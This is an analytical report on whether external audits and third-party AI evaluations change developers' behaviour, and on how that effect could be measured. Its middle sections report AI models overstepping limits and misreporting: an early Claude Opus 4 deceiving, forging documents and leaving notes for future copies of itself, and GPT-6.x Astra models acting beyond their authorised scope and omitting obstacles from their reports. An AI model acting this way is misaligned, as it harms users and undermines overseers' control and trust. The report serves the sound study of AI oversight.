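The first round of reports came out around the end of November 2024 and covered 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, X, YouTube and Wikipedia. A second round followed a year later. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. They found that the platforms met most of their duties but failed some, so several well-known services received a negative overall opinion. Counting negative opinions is therefore not much use, because a platform that fails one duty out of dozens gets the same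 label as one that fails half.

The replies are more useful to read. Platforms accepted many recommendations and gave dates for carrying them out. For others, they said they had already fixed the fault or that the auditor had misread the law. Outsiders can judge these arguments, which they can't do when a company promises to "take the findings seriously".

The audits seem weakest at judging whether the evidence in a risk assessment is good enough. The DSA doesn't define how much work a diligent assessment takes, and auditors relied a good deal on benchmarks from the platforms. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the first published risk assessments contained too little data to show whether the platforms' measures worked. If the groups were right, an auditor could give a positive rating to an assessment that a stricter reviewer would reject. The platforms also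 choose and pay their auditors, which is the kind of arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

A negative audit opinion doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, though the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. It had opened the investigation two years earlier and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before X published its first audit. The fine is therefore not evidence that audits help officials decide where to look next, though they may.

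AI developers would need much shorter deadlines than platforms have. The public waited more than a year to read the platforms' first risk assessments, which dated from the summer of 2023, and a developer may replace its best model two or three times in that period. Even the one-month limit on replies is too long for the invented case. If the reviewer delivers her finding ten days before the release, the developer's answer will be due nearly three weeks after the model goes on sale. A rule for AI should make the answer due before release, and postpone the release if the answer is late.

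## Whether external review changes what AI developers do

A developer can respond to every finding in a review on time without changing what it does. The evidence on whether reviews change developers' behavior consists of a few documented cases, mostly reported by the company or the reviewer, and some better-designed studies from other fields.

An external review could lead a developer to change the evaluation, the model or its safeguards, the decision to release, or company policy. Improving the evaluation makes people safer only if the developer acts on the result.

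### The evaluation: gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and retrain. A test of the released version can't show how dangerous a retrained one could be, so OpenAI did the retraining itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this "malicious fine-tuning", which aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted to know whether the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could reach "High", a level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's safety policy.

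Few outsiders have the equipment or skill to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI therefore asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days and did not ask METR whether it should release the model.

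METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency | All |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's best performance | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

The last column adds up to eight, but METR also writes that OpenAI adopted nine. The ninth is probably an urgent request that METR considered only partly met.

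In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers. It says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five, yet they must have made at least six of the 12 high-urgency ones. Perhaps some recommendations came from more than one reviewer, or OpenAI and METR counted differently.

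Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten the experts, so its result could determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected an early version of the test that had overestimated how well models performed, and retested all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on more examples of faulty procedures, reported how often the model had refused to answer, and added a similar test based on procedures that nobody had published online.

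OpenAI explained why it had rejected three of the urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave it information that no other test did.

Based on the improved evaluation, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that even the retrained model was below High capability, and the company released gpt-oss. On the new laboratory test, for instance, no model reached 36.4%, OpenAI's indicative threshold.

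OpenAI accepted advice that improved the test, but it was less willing to say what would have counted as a bad result, which would have limited its freedom to interpret the score. When METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process". METR asked again after OpenAI had published its paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had registered them.

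OpenAI probably wouldn't have made most of the smaller changes before release without the review, because they closely match what the reviewers asked for. I am less sure that the review led to the new laboratory test. Experts wrote its 156 questions and 12 other experts took it for comparison, which is a lot of work for a few weeks, so OpenAI may have started on it before anyone recommended it.

METR could have helped readers judge this by comparing the draft paper with the published one. It mentioned a difference between them when discussing the criteria for High, but OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because unreleased drafts are confidential. METR's agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the text, and METR removed the reference.

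The other well-documented changes of this kind are Anthropic's revisions to its risk reports after METR's reviews.

### The model and its safeguards: Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early version for deception and sabotage. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic quotes in the system card it published with the model, the early version deceived people strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo didn't think the early version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

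Anthropic released a later version. The company thought most of the behaviour arose because the early version obeyed harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating this obedience, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples containing such instructions. It didn't think this omission was the only cause, and changed its training in several ways. It reports that the final model very rarely obeys these instructions.

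Apollo's review may not be what made the model safer, because Anthropic writes that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had already seen. If so, Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem anyway. Apollo's advice may have made the work more urgent, and the public learned more from the review than it would have from a sentence about internal testing. Outsiders can't tell how much of the repair was due to Apollo, since Anthropic hasn't published a dated record of what each of them found.

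No one ran Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar tests of its own, Anthropic believed the final model would behave roughly like its other released models. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company hadn't hired Apollo again after such a warning. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* gives a better reason for a second round of testing, that an obvious fault can hide a subtler one. If a model obeys any harmful instruction it is given, testers may attribute its deception to obedience when the deception has another cause. A second assessment after the obedience was fixed could therefore have been nearly as valuable as the first.

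OpenAI and Anthropic said in September 2025 that government institutes had found weaknesses in their safeguards, which the companies then fixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI says it repaired them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about its protections against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to repairs. Anthropic says one way around its filters was so general that the company redesigned the system instead of blocking only that method.

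The evidence that review caused the change is stronger here than for Opus 4, because a company that repairs a specific flaw the day after hearing about it is very likely responding to the report. Someone else might have found the same flaws months later, but that person could have been an attacker. These repairs were also minor compared with delaying a model, so they are weak evidence of how a company responds to advice that is harder to follow.

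Developers also change their tests and models after accidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. METR and Redwood Research had investigated the attack, and OpenAI may have used their findings, but it would probably have built such a test without them after a public disaster of that size.

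### The release decision: GPT-6.1 Astra

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. It describes how experts' opinions contributed to its overall assessments but gives no example of a release that it delayed or cancelled because of those opinions.

The clearest case of a developer holding back a model came from internal testing. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued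 with a project without asking permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, which may be part of the same problem.

None of these accounts mentions an outside reviewer, so critics of external review could say that OpenAI's own staff were enough to stop the release. Outside pressure could still have made OpenAI's managers more cautious, even if no reviewer ever examined GPT-6.1. Outsiders had been watching the company closely for months, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* lists the Hugging Face attack, an intrusion into Australia's health system database and calls within the industry to slow down.

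We also know about this decision only because OpenAI announced it. A company could abandon several models each year after outside advice and never mention them.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1, but The Free Press Journal points out that OpenAI hadn't named the two safety tests on which GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor. Readers therefore can't check whether GPT-6.2 passed them. OpenAI had announced its embedded assessors only the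 day before the launch, so their new assessments couldn't have affected it.

Some outside findings had no visible effect on a release. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in a simulation. This seems at odds with OpenAI's score of 0% for unauthorised behaviour, though the two tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, has sections on AISI's and Apollo's tests, so OpenAI had at least some of their results by then. It released the model anyway and kept it on sale. OpenAI may have judged its safeguards good enough, and AISI stressed that no real systems were attacked.

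No outside review is publicly known to have clearly stopped a developer from releasing a model it wanted to release. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 comes closest, but Anthropic already shared most of Apollo's concerns. Government panels have a similar record, since departments usually rewrite an assessment after a panel rates it badly but often keep the policy it covers.

### Company policy: safety grades and promises

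The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. Developers can't stop a bad grade from being published, so the grades are a useful contrast to reviews that developers invite. Between the December 2024 and July 2025 editions, Anthropic's grade rose from a C to a C+ and OpenAI's from a D+ to a C.

The panel and the questions changed between editions, so a higher grade may not mean that a company became safer. A company can also improve its grade by disclosing what it already does. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing by naming the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, which had already tested its models.

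When companies did change something between editions, there was usually another explanation. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI got credit as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but it published the policy after press reports about restrictive agreements with departing staff. xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, a month after receiving a D, but it had already released a draft that February. By July 2026 xAI's grade had fallen to an F. The grades may still have helped employees argue for such changes inside their companies, though nobody has shown that they did.

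The promises of embedded evaluators in September 2026 were a larger change of policy. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI made its promise after the details of the Hugging Face attack came out and after Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme. Reviewers helped establish those details, so they may deserve some credit for the promise. But either the attack itself or competition with Anthropic could be enough to explain it.

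### Inspected workplaces and audited products

None of these cases shows what the developer would have done without a review. Researchers need a comparison group to find that out, and nobody has yet randomly assigned AI developers to external review. The Gujarat experiment compared two ways of choosing and paying auditors, but every factory in it had audits, so it couldn't measure the effect of an audit compared with none.

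Workplace inspections offer a closer comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

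Although the inspections were random, the comparison firms weren't chosen entirely at random. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, an appraisal of the study, explains that the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose comparison firms from the same industry and region. Some of those firms might have differed in ways the data didn't record. The department rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. It gained some confidence because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

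The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces by a real lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, describes 13,251 workplaces, mostly with injury rates two to four times the national average. Over four years, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not selected. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

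This probably understates the effect of an inspection. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected, and correcting for this raises the reduction to about 4% (0.03 / 0.8). Inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the following three years. Each inspection cost the agency $3,400, so if the estimate of 0.8 serious injuries avoided per inspection is right, it spent about $4,250 for each injury it prevented.

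I would give more weight to the larger study, which had the better design and found a smaller effect. It doesn't refute the smaller study, because the two measured different injuries at different firms. The smaller effect is a reason to expect external review to change AI developers' behaviour only modestly. The workplace inspectors could also issue fines, which AI reviewers can't, and an inspector can recognise an unguarded saw much more easily than a reviewer can recognise a model that hides its goals.

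In 2017, researchers tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies that December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups with the most and fewest mistakes:

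| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they did. The audit therefore probably at least sped up the improvement.

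The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their products in 2017. They might have improved just as fast as the companies in the first audit, but from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies for specific reasons rather than at random: Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had commented on the first audit.

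A company can also improve on the audited test without improving much elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini warned that companies might have tuned their products to the photographs used in the audit. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the repeat audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Without the repeat audit, people might have believed that IBM had almost solved the problem.

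### Why published cases mislead

Published cases can overstate how often external review changes what developers do, because companies like to announce improvements. Suppose developers commission 20 reviews in a year and ten lead to a real change. If eight of those ten become public but only two of the other ten do, 80% of the published reviews will have led to a change, compared with 50% of all reviews.

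The bias begins before anyone writes a report. A developer that invites reviewers probably cares more about safety than one that refuses, and would have fixed more problems on its own. It may also choose questions it expects to do well on, or where the advice will be easy to follow. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days in the gpt-oss review was sensible with a release approaching, but it ruled out the most time-consuming recommendations and so raised the share that OpenAI could adopt.

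Reviewers have their own reason to exaggerate the effect of their reviews, since a story about a model that became safer helps them attract donors, clients and recruits. When a company and its reviewer agree that a review was valuable, they may be right, but both benefit from saying so.

Published cases can also make reviews look less useful than they are. If engineers improve a test because they know METR will review it, the improvement won't appear in the review's recommendations. The published record also leaves out cases where a developer quietly drops a model after private advice.

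### How to measure the effect

With little extra work, a developer and its reviewer could learn much more from their next review. Before the reviewer begins, the developer should write down its claims, its confidence in each, the faults it already knows about, and the changes it plans to make, with dates. Otherwise the developer can say afterwards that it was going to fix everything anyway, and the reviewer can take credit for repairs that were already under way.

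A developer can keep its plans confidential and still prove that it didn't rewrite them. It can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different code. When the review ends, the developer shows the file to someone both sides trust, who recalculates the code and checks that it matches. After the gpt-oss review, METR suggested that developers also share their thresholds in advance.

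The reviewer then keeps a dated log of every issue, including those the developer rejects. This is an invented example:

| Issue | Reported | Already planned? | Developer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial too small to detect a doubled risk | 3 March | No | Rejected | Model released on 20 March |
| Filter misses questions in Portuguese | 4 March | Yes, for April | Accepted | Fixed on 10 March |
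| Scores lack confidence intervals | 4 March | No | Accepted | Fixed on 6 March |

The developer could announce that it had acted on two of three findings, but the log shows that the review probably caused one small repair, led to another a few weeks sooner, and failed to change what mattered most. A shared log would also have prevented the confusion over how many recommendations OpenAI received about gpt-oss and how many it adopted.

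Staggering the reviews can show what the developer would have noticed by itself in the following weeks, which the log still can't. Suppose a developer will have all six sections of a risk report reviewed within six months, and draws lots to decide which three go first. Before the other three reviews begin, a judge who doesn't know which sections have been reviewed rates how much each has improved. There are 20 ways to choose three sections out of six, so if review has no effect, the three reviewed sections will be the three most improved only one time in 20. With 12 sections, six of them reviewed first, the chance is one in 924, so it would help if several developers contributed sections.

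The sections aren't fully separate, because the same people may work on several of them. If the biology team receives a good criticism of its statistics and shares it with the cybersecurity team, both sections will improve and the comparison will underestimate the effect of review.

Reviewers could also delay reporting a random half of the minor issues they find. If they find 40, they could report 20 immediately and the other 20 a month later. If the developer fixes 12 of the reported issues and four of the withheld ones during that month, it would probably have fixed about four of the reported ones anyway, so the review caused roughly eight repairs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. Reviewers must report serious issues at once, so this method measures only the effect on minor ones.

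A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first review can help estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws in a report, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found. If she found about half of all the flaws, the report has about 20. Together they found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones.

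The second reviewer should also examine the revised report, still without seeing the first review. If the developer has corrected only the flaws the first reviewer listed, and similar flaws remain, it has learned to satisfy that reviewer. If it has also corrected flaws that nobody had pointed out, it has probably changed how it works.

The log and the sealed plan would take a few hours of staff time. A second reviewer could double the cost of a review, so a developer might assign one to a randomly chosen fifth of its reports. The developer should commit in advance to publishing the results of all these comparisons, including those where the review made no difference.
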